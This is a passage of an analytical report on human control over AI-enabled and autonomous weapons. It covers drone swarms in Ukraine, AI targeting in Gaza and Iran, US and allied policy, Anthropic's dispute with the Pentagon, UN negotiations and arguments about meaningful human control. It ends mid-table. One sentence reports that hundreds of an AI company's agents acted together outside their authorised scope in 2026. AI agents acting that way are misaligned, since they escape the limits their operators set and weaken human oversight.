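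Independent analysts describe the achievement as limited in scale. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, finds that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. It says that current technology is best described as one operator running several platforms. Veselov agrees that neither side has reached swarm warfare at scale, but he says the Swarmer system shows elements of real swarm behaviour. The accounts are compatible, since a few units may regularly use groups of three while most of the fighting is still done by other means.

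Russia sends hundreds of drones at once, mixed with decoys, to overload Ukrainian air defences. Veselov knows of no public evidence that the Shahed drones share out targets or reorganise after losses, though some decoys may relay communications. RUSI cites evidence that salvos of hundreds have been less efficient than smaller ones, and links this to a lack of good planning software.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, shows that people can coordinate a large drone attack in advance, without a swarm. Ukraine used 117 drones after 18 months of preparation. RUSI calls the attack "swarm-like", but Veselov points out that the drones did not act as a group. People had already chosen the targets, launch positions and timing.

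Swarmer says that humans approve strikes, but published descriptions of its missions do not make clear who chooses the target. If the operator marks a particular trench and the drones decide only which of them hits it, the weapon would fit the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous. If the operator marks a wide area and the drones choose targets within it, the weapon would be autonomous. The descriptions refer to an "area" without giving its size, so they are compatible with both.

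### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

With decision-support systems, a person may approve every target, and the dispute is about how much that approval means. The Israeli military reportedly used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, though the military denies using AI to identify militants.

Officers can treat a program's list of names as leads to investigate or as decisions that need only a signature, and the software would look the same in both cases. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know how many names the officers rejected, how long they spent on each name and what independent evidence they consulted. These records belong to the Israeli military, so outsiders have to weigh the allegation against the denial without them.

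The United States used AI for targeting in its war with Iran in 2026. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that the Maven Smart System helped to generate and prioritise targets at an unprecedented pace. The defence contractor Palantir built Maven, which ran Anthropic's language model Claude. Summers's article is commentary and links to a March Washington Post report for this claim.

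He argues that AI differs from earlier military technology because it "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. The facts he gives do not fully support this. A system that proposes and ranks targets strongly influences the verdict, but a person can still reject its proposals. How often people did so in Iran would show whether he is right in practice.

Summers sees automated air defences as the closest precedent, but a limited one, because they work within a narrow range of conditions and to parameters that people set in advance. The Tornado case makes these limits less reassuring, because people had also set Patriot's parameters in advance, but far too broadly.

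During the same war, a deadly strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Press coverage has connected the strike with the Pentagon's use of AI, which reportedly helped produce targets for the American campaign. That reported role does not establish whether software proposed the school as a target.

Several explanations would fit what is known. Software might have nominated the site. An analyst might have nominated it from an old record, and software might then have ranked it without accounting for the record's age. Software might have played no part, or a weapon aimed at something else might have missed and hit the site. Each explanation would involve a different mistake and call for a different remedy. To choose between them, investigators would need to know who or what created the target's entry, the date of the information in it, how the software ranked it and what the reviewers saw, because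 an officer's approval of the strike would not show where the mistake occurred.

In September 2026, witnesses told a US congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), from November, lists questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm.

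### The Libyan drone

A UN panel's brief description of the Kargu-2 drone operating without a data link in Libya in 2020 does not prove that the drone carried out an autonomous attack, though many people took it as proof.

That conclusion requires evidence that the drone could attack without a link, that it was in that mode on the day, that it chose its own target and that it carried out the attack. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. In particular, the lack of a link doesn't show that the machine chose the target. The Spiderweb drones could also continue after losing their signal, but their operators had selected the target groups. The manufacturer's denial is not conclusive either, since the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

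Better evidence may be impossible to get. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave few traces, such as operator logs or video. An attack with no human involvement could therefore be among the hardest to prove. The Libyan record doesn't establish whether one took place.

### Missing records and missing comparisons

The Tornado inquiry was unusually well informed because the victims were allies. The British board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, and the US Army cooperated. Investigators can rarely expect such evidence and cooperation when a weapon kills enemy soldiers or foreign civilians. Civilian incidents can also leave better records than wartime ones. For example, after hundreds of an AI company's agents acted together outside their authorised scope in July 2026, METR, a group that evaluates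 AI models, was able to examine their behaviour and reasoning.

Secrecy hides both successes and failures. Selective disclosure is worse, because it can mislead even when every published figure is true. Suppose 20 units try a new system that has no effect, and each has a 10% chance of doubling its deliveries that month for some other reason, such as better weather or more drones. There is an 88% chance that at least one unit will double its deliveries. If a ministry publicises only that unit's result, readers will see an accurate figure but learn nothing from it about the system.

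Ukraine's claim about cargo deliveries may well be better founded than this, but the ministry gives no figures for similar battalions without the software, or for how many drones each battalion flew. The evidence from Swarmer's 100 operations is also incomplete, because the officer's account omits how many succeeded and how three separately piloted drones would have done against the same trenches.

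Comparison groups are difficult to arrange in a war, but sometimes possible. A supply unit could choose at random which days to use group control and which to use ordinary piloting, and record every flight, including those in which it lost a drone. Attacks are much harder to compare fairly because commanders choose the method to suit the target. The new software will look better than it is if they save it for easy targets, and worse if they use it when jamming is heaviest.

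| Case | What the machines did | What people did | Who attests it | What is disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Classified a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Trusted the classification and fired within about a minute | UK Ministry of Defence; US Central Command | How much blame belongs to the transponder and how much to Patriot's criteria, rules and training |
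| F-18, 2003 | Reported a false missile, launched automatically and homed in on the aircraft | Ordered launchers to ready without meaning to fire | Hawley; in outline, the Defense Science Board | Whether the tactical director should have aborted the missile |
| Ukrainian cargo drones, 2026 | Flew planned routes as a group without GPS | Marked the area and took control for the last minutes | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | Group size, losses and how much the software contributed |
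| Ukrainian heavy bombers, 2026 | Flew planned routes, up to five per pilot | Connected briefly to line up each strike | Euromaidan Press | What the drones do if the link fails near the target |
| Swarmer groups in Ukraine | Chose which drone attacked and when, usually in groups of three | Marked the area and authorised the attack | A Ukrainian officer, through the press; the company | Success rate, size of the area and whether use is routine |
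| Russian mass attacks | Mostly followed assigned routes, among decoys | Planned the routes and timing | Militarnyi | Whether some decoys also relay communications |
| Lavender, Gaza | Reportedly marked people as suspected militants | Reviewed the output, to a disputed extent | Press reports; the Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants | Whether officers investigated the names or merely approved them |
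| Maven, Iran war, 2026 | Helped to generate and rank targets | Formally decided on strikes | Summers, linking to the Washington Post | How often people rejected its proposals |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Not established | Not established | The strike itself is reported; an AI role is not confirmed | Whether software nominated or ranked the site |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Reportedly operated without a data link | Launched it; what they entered beforehand is unknown | A UN panel; the manufacturer disputes full autonomy | Whether the drone chose a target and attacked it |

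## What governments have written about the human's role

In most of these wartime cases, a person approved or authorised something, and people disagree about how much that person had to know and decide. Governments have written rules and principles on this, but the American, British and NATO versions all depend on the word "appropriate", which leaves much of the answer to whoever applies them. The United States also has a review procedure for autonomous weapons, and in June 2026 its president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive that contains it.

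### How a weapon passes the Pentagon's review

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can choose its own targets generally needs senior approval. If the six search aircraft were armed and had a mode for choosing their own targets, putting a supervisor at a console would not exempt them from review. The exemption for supervised weapons is for defending bases, ships and vehicles, and these aircraft would be going out to find targets to attack.

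The 2023 revision made this procedure easier to follow without making it much stricter. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to act as a clearing house, according to Breaking Defense. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change". He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) read the directive in much the same way, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

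The 2012 version of the policy exempted cyber weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, so a group of software agents that attacked computer networks would not have needed senior approval. The review procedure is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

### The order to rewrite the directive

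The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also test AI systems rigorously and ensure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These aims are in tension, and the memorandum doesn't settle whether the directive's senior reviews count as unnecessary barriers.

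The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This leaves open whether a person has to do the monitoring, which matters a great deal for a group of armed aircraft that has lost its communications link. The group is no longer controllable if only a person counts, but it might be if an onboard program does. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

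A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) credits the existing procedures with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area, can be stopped and resist an opponent's manipulation. He fears that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He adds that a country hosting US forces might close its bases or airspace to them if an American weapon killed civilians there, which would give an opponent a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

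Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first. But a reliable weapon can still attack without anyone's approval, and Horowitz suggested that Congress could pass a law requiring a human to make the decision to use force.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not published an update, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a new one without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

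### An unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the US military approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures for deciding what its forces fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Outsiders know about it from a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", which would take the human out of the loop.

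The same document warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. It also warns forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and states that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The chapter on the future indicates what the military expects to need, but it does not authorise any particular weapon, since Directive 3000.09 still governs that.

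When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, which describes present systems in a similar way. But the assurance is narrower than it sounds, because the official did not define a "critical" decision and denied only that AI selects or strikes targets autonomously. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can launch without an operator's approval, but its computer applies criteria that engineers wrote in advance, so the official might not count it as AI. The official also made no promise about future systems.

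### What Congress requires and what it has proposed

The Pentagon can waive the senior review when the need is urgent. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, part of the annual defence policy law and archived by AGORA, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The rule also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09.

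Because the 30 days begin when the Pentagon issues the waiver, a weapon could be in use for weeks before Congress hears about it. The number of notices is also a poor measure of human control. If the rewritten directive made fewer weapons subject to senior review, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices, even if people had less control over the weapons than before.

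In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more detailed rules in its draft of the law for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the main requirements:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or stop it.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
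- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Testers must check performance in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.
- AI must not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also turn the directive's review procedure into law. Its requirement for records could be especially useful to investigators of a strike like the one in Minab, who could see how any software involved had chosen or ranked the target.

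Jamming makes the supervision requirement harder to apply. If the law requires supervision throughout an attack, an aircraft that is out of contact cannot legally attack on its own, but it can if the law only requires a design that allows supervision while the link works. The second reading would suit the Pentagon better, but an opponent could then remove Congress's safeguard by jamming the link.

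Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee was not trying to slow their spread. Liang also reports that the office responsible for the realistic tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but leaves it more discretion. When the committees finished in June, it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive in the final law. As NOTUS points out, the Senate text does not detail what its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", would require in practice.

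### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that set the timetable, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

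It is unclear how much of this needs Congress's approval. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm the commander and some of the planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Under the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation.

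The mission statement in the memo is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. It does not mention human control, which is unsurprising in a one-page memo about organisation, and the command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09. But the command could influence how strictly the Pentagon tests its weapons. The Senate committee's draft includes a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. The people under pressure to field a weapon would then also help decide whether it was ready, which is a good reason to keep the Pentagon's separate testing office involved. The services are already in a hurry, and Army guidance from 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires, meaning artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028.

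### The dispute with Anthropic

Software suppliers can also try to limit how armed forces use their products. Anthropic, whose language model Claude ran inside the Maven targeting system during the Iran war, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition in which Anthropic gives its version of its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September, it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon rejected this and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The label bars defence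 contractors from using the company's products in their Pentagon work, and the government has traditionally reserved it for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The Pentagon worried that a supplier's restrictions might stop the software from working when forces needed it. A headquarters that had built its planning around a model could find during a battle that the model would not perform a task the Pentagon considered lawful.

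Since US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" includes them. This helps explain why the Pentagon could resist the limit on autonomous weapons while saying that its AI does not select or strike targets. That statement describes the department's current practice, which it can change on its own, but it would have needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

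On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor as this kind of risk for enforcing its restrictions honestly and openly. Her point has some practical force, because planners who know about a restriction can choose another model.

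Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. None of these rulings decides whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, or how much control a person should keep.

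NSPM-11 has made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Suppliers are therefore much less able to insist on a human role, and the limits will have to come mainly from Congress and the Pentagon's own rules.

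### Britain, NATO, China and Russia

America's allies use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares several formulations in a 2026 article.

| Government or group | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | How much judgment is appropriate |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight", within a wider framework that speaks of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | How much involvement a given context requires |
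| NATO, 2021, revised in 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | Whether the responsible person must be able to intervene |
| 42 states in a joint statement, 2025 | "Meaningful human control" | What makes control meaningful |

The wording matters when a group of armed aircraft loses its communications link. Under the American standard, a commander could claim to have exercised judgment before launch by choosing the area, time limit and kind of target. The British phrase is harder to reconcile with an aircraft nobody can see, because "oversight" suggests that someone is watching, although "appropriate" leaves some room for interpretation. NATO refers to human responsibility rather than human judgment. Its principle might allow the most independence of the three, because an officer can be responsible for an attack without being able to stop it.

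The Cove treats the three as closely related because they all rest on the same law of war, and it distinguishes them by the procedures, training and checks that each implies. Australia had not chosen among them in its published doctrine, and it did not sign the 42-state statement.

China and Russia have set out their views in papers for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. In its 2022 paper, China distinguishes unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and lists five features of the unacceptable kind: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage of its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn to do more than people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. China could then support a ban and still build almost any weapon its forces would want.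 Russia accepts the principle of human control in its papers but lets each state decide what form that control takes, which makes the principle hard for outsiders to enforce.

### The United Nations decision of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts specific weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

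The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker, A News reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, so even a successful process will miss his deadline by about two years. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

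The International Committee of the Red Cross also regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them. The Red Cross pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Even with that support, a binding protocol would apply only to the countries that joined it.

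### How a rule works in an operation

An official text can require human judgment without showing how anyone exercises it. Outsiders cannot even tell which weapons have been reviewed under the American directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would have to. The notices about waivers may tell Congress more, but the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex.

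A published approval would still be limited evidence, because reviewers judge a weapon's design before it goes into service and units decide later how to use it. A review of Patriot's design years earlier could not have tested the standby rule that contributed to the loss of the F-18, because commanders adopted that rule during the war.

A rule that a person must approve each target also leaves open how carefully that person must check it. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence and does not replace them. *+972 Magazine*, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that people sometimes approved Lavender's recommendations in about 20 seconds. The military rejects the magazine's figures. Both accounts, as The Cove summarises them, are compatible with a rule that requires human approval.

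In allied operations, the standard that applies may be another country's. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a strike recommended by an ally's software. The intelligence behind the target also comes from the ally, from people the commander has never met, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, but there is no written procedure for deciding. According to the article, Australian commanders in a coalition in practice use whatever standard the ally has built into the tool.

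The article proposes procedures that units could write for themselves. An operator would state the recommendation, the software's confidence in it, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one aloud. Higher-risk strikes would need a second person's approval. The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", which is the most useful of these checks if the software and the commander are relying on the same bad data. After the strike, the unit would record the model, its confidence and any doubts about the data. If the unit filled in these records honestly, reviewers could use them to see how people had exercised judgment. Each check also takes some of the 90 seconds, so units would need to rehearse them within that limit, and the article reports no trial of such rehearsals.

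## Legal and ethical arguments about how much control is enough

Checks such as a second approval help only while someone can still stop the weapon. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a person must always be able to stop it or whether good decisions before launch can be enough. Much of the dispute concerns the phrase "meaningful human control".

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. The group wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks.

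The British government promised human control in June 2013, when a minister told Parliament that a few defensive systems could run automatically but that a person always set the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). The minister was counting decisions made in advance as control. Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" control should rule out a person who only presses a button when a computer prompts them to.

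UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that people soon began to shorten "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". It was then unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, its selection of targets or each attack. Even the full phrase is ambiguous for a group of six drones. Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, notes that an "attack" in law can be a larger combined operation, so one decision might cover all six.

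In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven found that the idea still had no detailed theory. They proposed two conditions, which Wood quotes:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
- **Tracing:** its actions must trace back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them.

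A drone fails the tracking condition when it attacks a tank that a family is sheltering beside, even if the officer who launched it would have held fire. If the drone instead holds fire because of a learned pattern nobody understands, it may be responding to the right reason, but it fails the tracing condition.

Neither condition requires a communications link, so a system could in principle meet both with nobody watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to everything that matters morally. That conclusion rests partly on the limits of the technology, so better technology could weaken it.

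### Legal judgement

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, a rule called proportionality. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules. Critics of autonomous weapons argue from these duties as follows:

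1. Before an attack, someone must judge whether the target is military, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether more could be done to avoid it.
2. The answers depend on circumstances at the time, which no rule written beforehand can fully anticipate.
3. Only a person can make these judgements.
4. Therefore, a person must make them at the time of each attack.

The best reply is that a person must make the judgment, but not necessarily at the time of the attack. Wood argues that the law does not require weapons to respond to reasons, because the duties belong to the people who use them. A soldier has to decide whether using a grenade is acceptable before throwing it. Wood also imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night.

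Relying on the commander's earlier judgement works well when little can change before the strike. A grenade takes seconds, but a group of drones might search a valley for 40 minutes. If there is a 5% chance in every ten minutes that civilians will arrive, the chance over the search is about 19%. The military advantage can also change, for instance if the enemy column begins to surrender. Wood accepts that longer distances and delays call for more precautions. The commander's judgement is therefore valid only for a limited time, and the critics' argument gets stronger as that time runs out.

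### The responsibility gap

The next argument is about who answers for a wrongful death:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a death only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. When an independent system chooses among permitted targets, its designers, commander and operator may all be unable to foresee or prevent a particular choice.
3. A machine cannot bear responsibility.
4. Therefore, nobody will be responsible for some wrongful deaths.

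Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that there is no such gap in responsibility, because people always make a chain of decisions before a system goes into use, and this creates a chain of responsibility. Wood gives the example of someone who fires blindly into the air, who cannot control where each bullet lands but is plainly to blame for firing.

The reply is convincing when somebody took an unreasonable risk, but less so when everyone acted reasonably or several people each made a small mistake. Many human decisions led to the loss of the F-18 in 2003, and people still disagreed about whether the tactical director deserved a reprimand. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that greater autonomy spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who caused what. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human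 Agency in the Military Domain* calls this distributed agency and doubts that the problem is straightforward to solve.

The problem is worse when several programs work in a chain, because the people responsible for each program could do their own part properly without anyone having judged the whole chain. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes three programs that the US military tested in 2020. TITAN compiled data from many sources, Prometheus used it to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired the targets with weapons. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, cites another Army lawyer's view that Directive 3000.09 governs none of them, because none is a weapon system.

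An army could name one commander who answers for everything a group of machines does. That would formally close the responsibility gap, but it could mean punishing someone for a death they had no way to foresee, which is the unfairness the argument began with. It makes more sense to hold commanders responsible for what they can control, such as setting the limits, checking the test results and refusing to launch. Hepworth and colleagues prefer to hold the whole unit accountable. This may help the unit learn from mistakes, but a criminal court still has to try individuals.

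### Approval at machine speed

Some people on both sides of the debate accept the argument from speed:

1. Approving a decision gives a person control only if they have the time and information to reject it.
2. Software that proposes actions faster than anyone can check them leaves too little of either.
3. Therefore, approval at machine speed is control in name only.

Article 36 used the example of the button-presser to demand more human control at the time of the attack. Annett and Giordano draw the opposite conclusion and want to move control into the software, before the attack.

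The obvious reply is that armies choose how fast these systems work. They can limit the number of proposals or require human approval only for a few serious decisions, and reviewers in experiments catch many errors. In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano themselves call for compulsory human checkpoints at defined "escalation thresholds", along with auditable records. This is hard to reconcile with their later claim that approving a strike comes too late, unless the checkpoint comes earlier, for example before the software starts positioning forces for an attack.

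Defenders must respond before an incoming missile arrives, so speed is a good reason to automate missile defence, but not to hurry an attack on a building that will still be there the next day.

### The argument from competition

In 2025 Alex Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, predicted that forces run by AI agents would win before weaker opponents understood that the fight had begun. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes him as an example of a wider belief, which leads to this argument:

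1. Systems that wait for people are slower, and an opponent can stop them by jamming.
2. The slower side tends to lose.
3. Some opponents will use independent systems.
4. Therefore, a country that refuses such systems will tend to lose to one that accepts them.

Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, answers that this kind of warfare is a choice that law and policy can still shape. That is true of countries acting together, but less helpful to one country that faces an armed opponent. A simple game shows why. The numbers are one side's results, and higher is better:

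| | Opponent keeps people in control | Opponent uses independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in control | 3 | 1 |
| Use independent systems | 4 | 2 |

A side gains a point by switching to independent systems, whatever its opponent does. But if both sides switch, each gets 2 instead of 3. With these payoffs, the competition argument also supports an agreement not to switch. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, because the two kinds of system may differ only by a software setting.

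The numbers also leave out accidents. If friendly fire, civilian deaths or unwanted escalation caused by independent systems lower their own side's score by more than one point, keeping people in control is better whatever the opponent does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the advantage of speed is once accidents are counted. This probably differs between tasks, so a country could accept independent navigation and missile defence but refuse independent selection of targets.

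Even if the argument is correct, it establishes only what is advantageous. A country must still obey the law of war when its opponent ignores it. Annett notes that competition rewards decisions made at computer speed, while the law still holds people responsible.

### A defence of weapons off the loop

Wood's article is a defence of weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch, which he calls "off the loop". He objects to definitions of meaningful human control that require live supervision, because they amount to a ban in disguise. They would also rule out many missile defences already in use, and perhaps ordinary munitions that scatter over an area. His own argument runs roughly like this:

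1. A weapon does not decide anything. It carries out a process that people set up.
2. People can narrow the possible results by choosing the hardware, the place and time, and the description of the target.
3. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee and limit its results, it extends their will.
4. A weapon that extends its user's will is under meaningful human control, even when nobody can recall it.

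Some limits on a weapon are physical. For example, one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city 50 miles away. Others are settings, such as a list of markings that identify what it must not attack, or a rule that readings from several sensors must match before it attacks. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

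He contrasts these weapons with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over their judgement. His main example is decision-support software that makes its recommendation before the officer has thought about the case. On this view, an officer who approves every target may have less control than one who launches a weapon and cannot call it back.

Wood's argument is a useful correction to the idea that having a human in the loop is always safer, but it compares a careful weapon user with a careless software user. A commander can copy a weapon's limits from the last mission without thinking, and an analyst can investigate every recommendation the software makes. Wood acknowledges that not all decision-support systems have this effect.

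Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) objects that autonomous weapons would give machines a power over life and death that only humans have held. Wood answers that machines have no such power because they cannot decide anything. This may settle who is the author of the attack, but the weapon could still kill someone whom no person chose. Artillery can also do this, so anyone who objects to it only in autonomous weapons needs to explain the difference.

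The defence depends on large assumptions. Users must act in good faith and know what the weapon can and cannot do, and the weapon must not learn in the field. Wood also says he is not arguing for the use of such weapons, only that lack of control is not a reason to forbid all of them.

The argument is fairly convincing for a single weapon. If a commander sends the anti-tank weapon into a small area for an hour at night, it may hit a tank, hit a bulldozer or find nothing. The commander can think about each outcome in advance and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

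Wood's standard is unclear in borderline cases, though. He says that the person firing blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently. Elsewhere, he says control requires being able to reasonably foresee the outcome, which that person cannot do. If the blind shooter does have control, then we can infer very little about whether an attack is acceptable from the fact that someone had control. Wood could reply that control is only a minimum requirement.

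### From one weapon to many

All of Wood's main examples are single weapons. Suppose instead that six drones each have a 1% chance of mistaking a particular bulldozer for a tank, and that their errors are independent. The danger depends on how they share information:

| Rule for the group | Average number of drones that wrongly attack |
|---|---|
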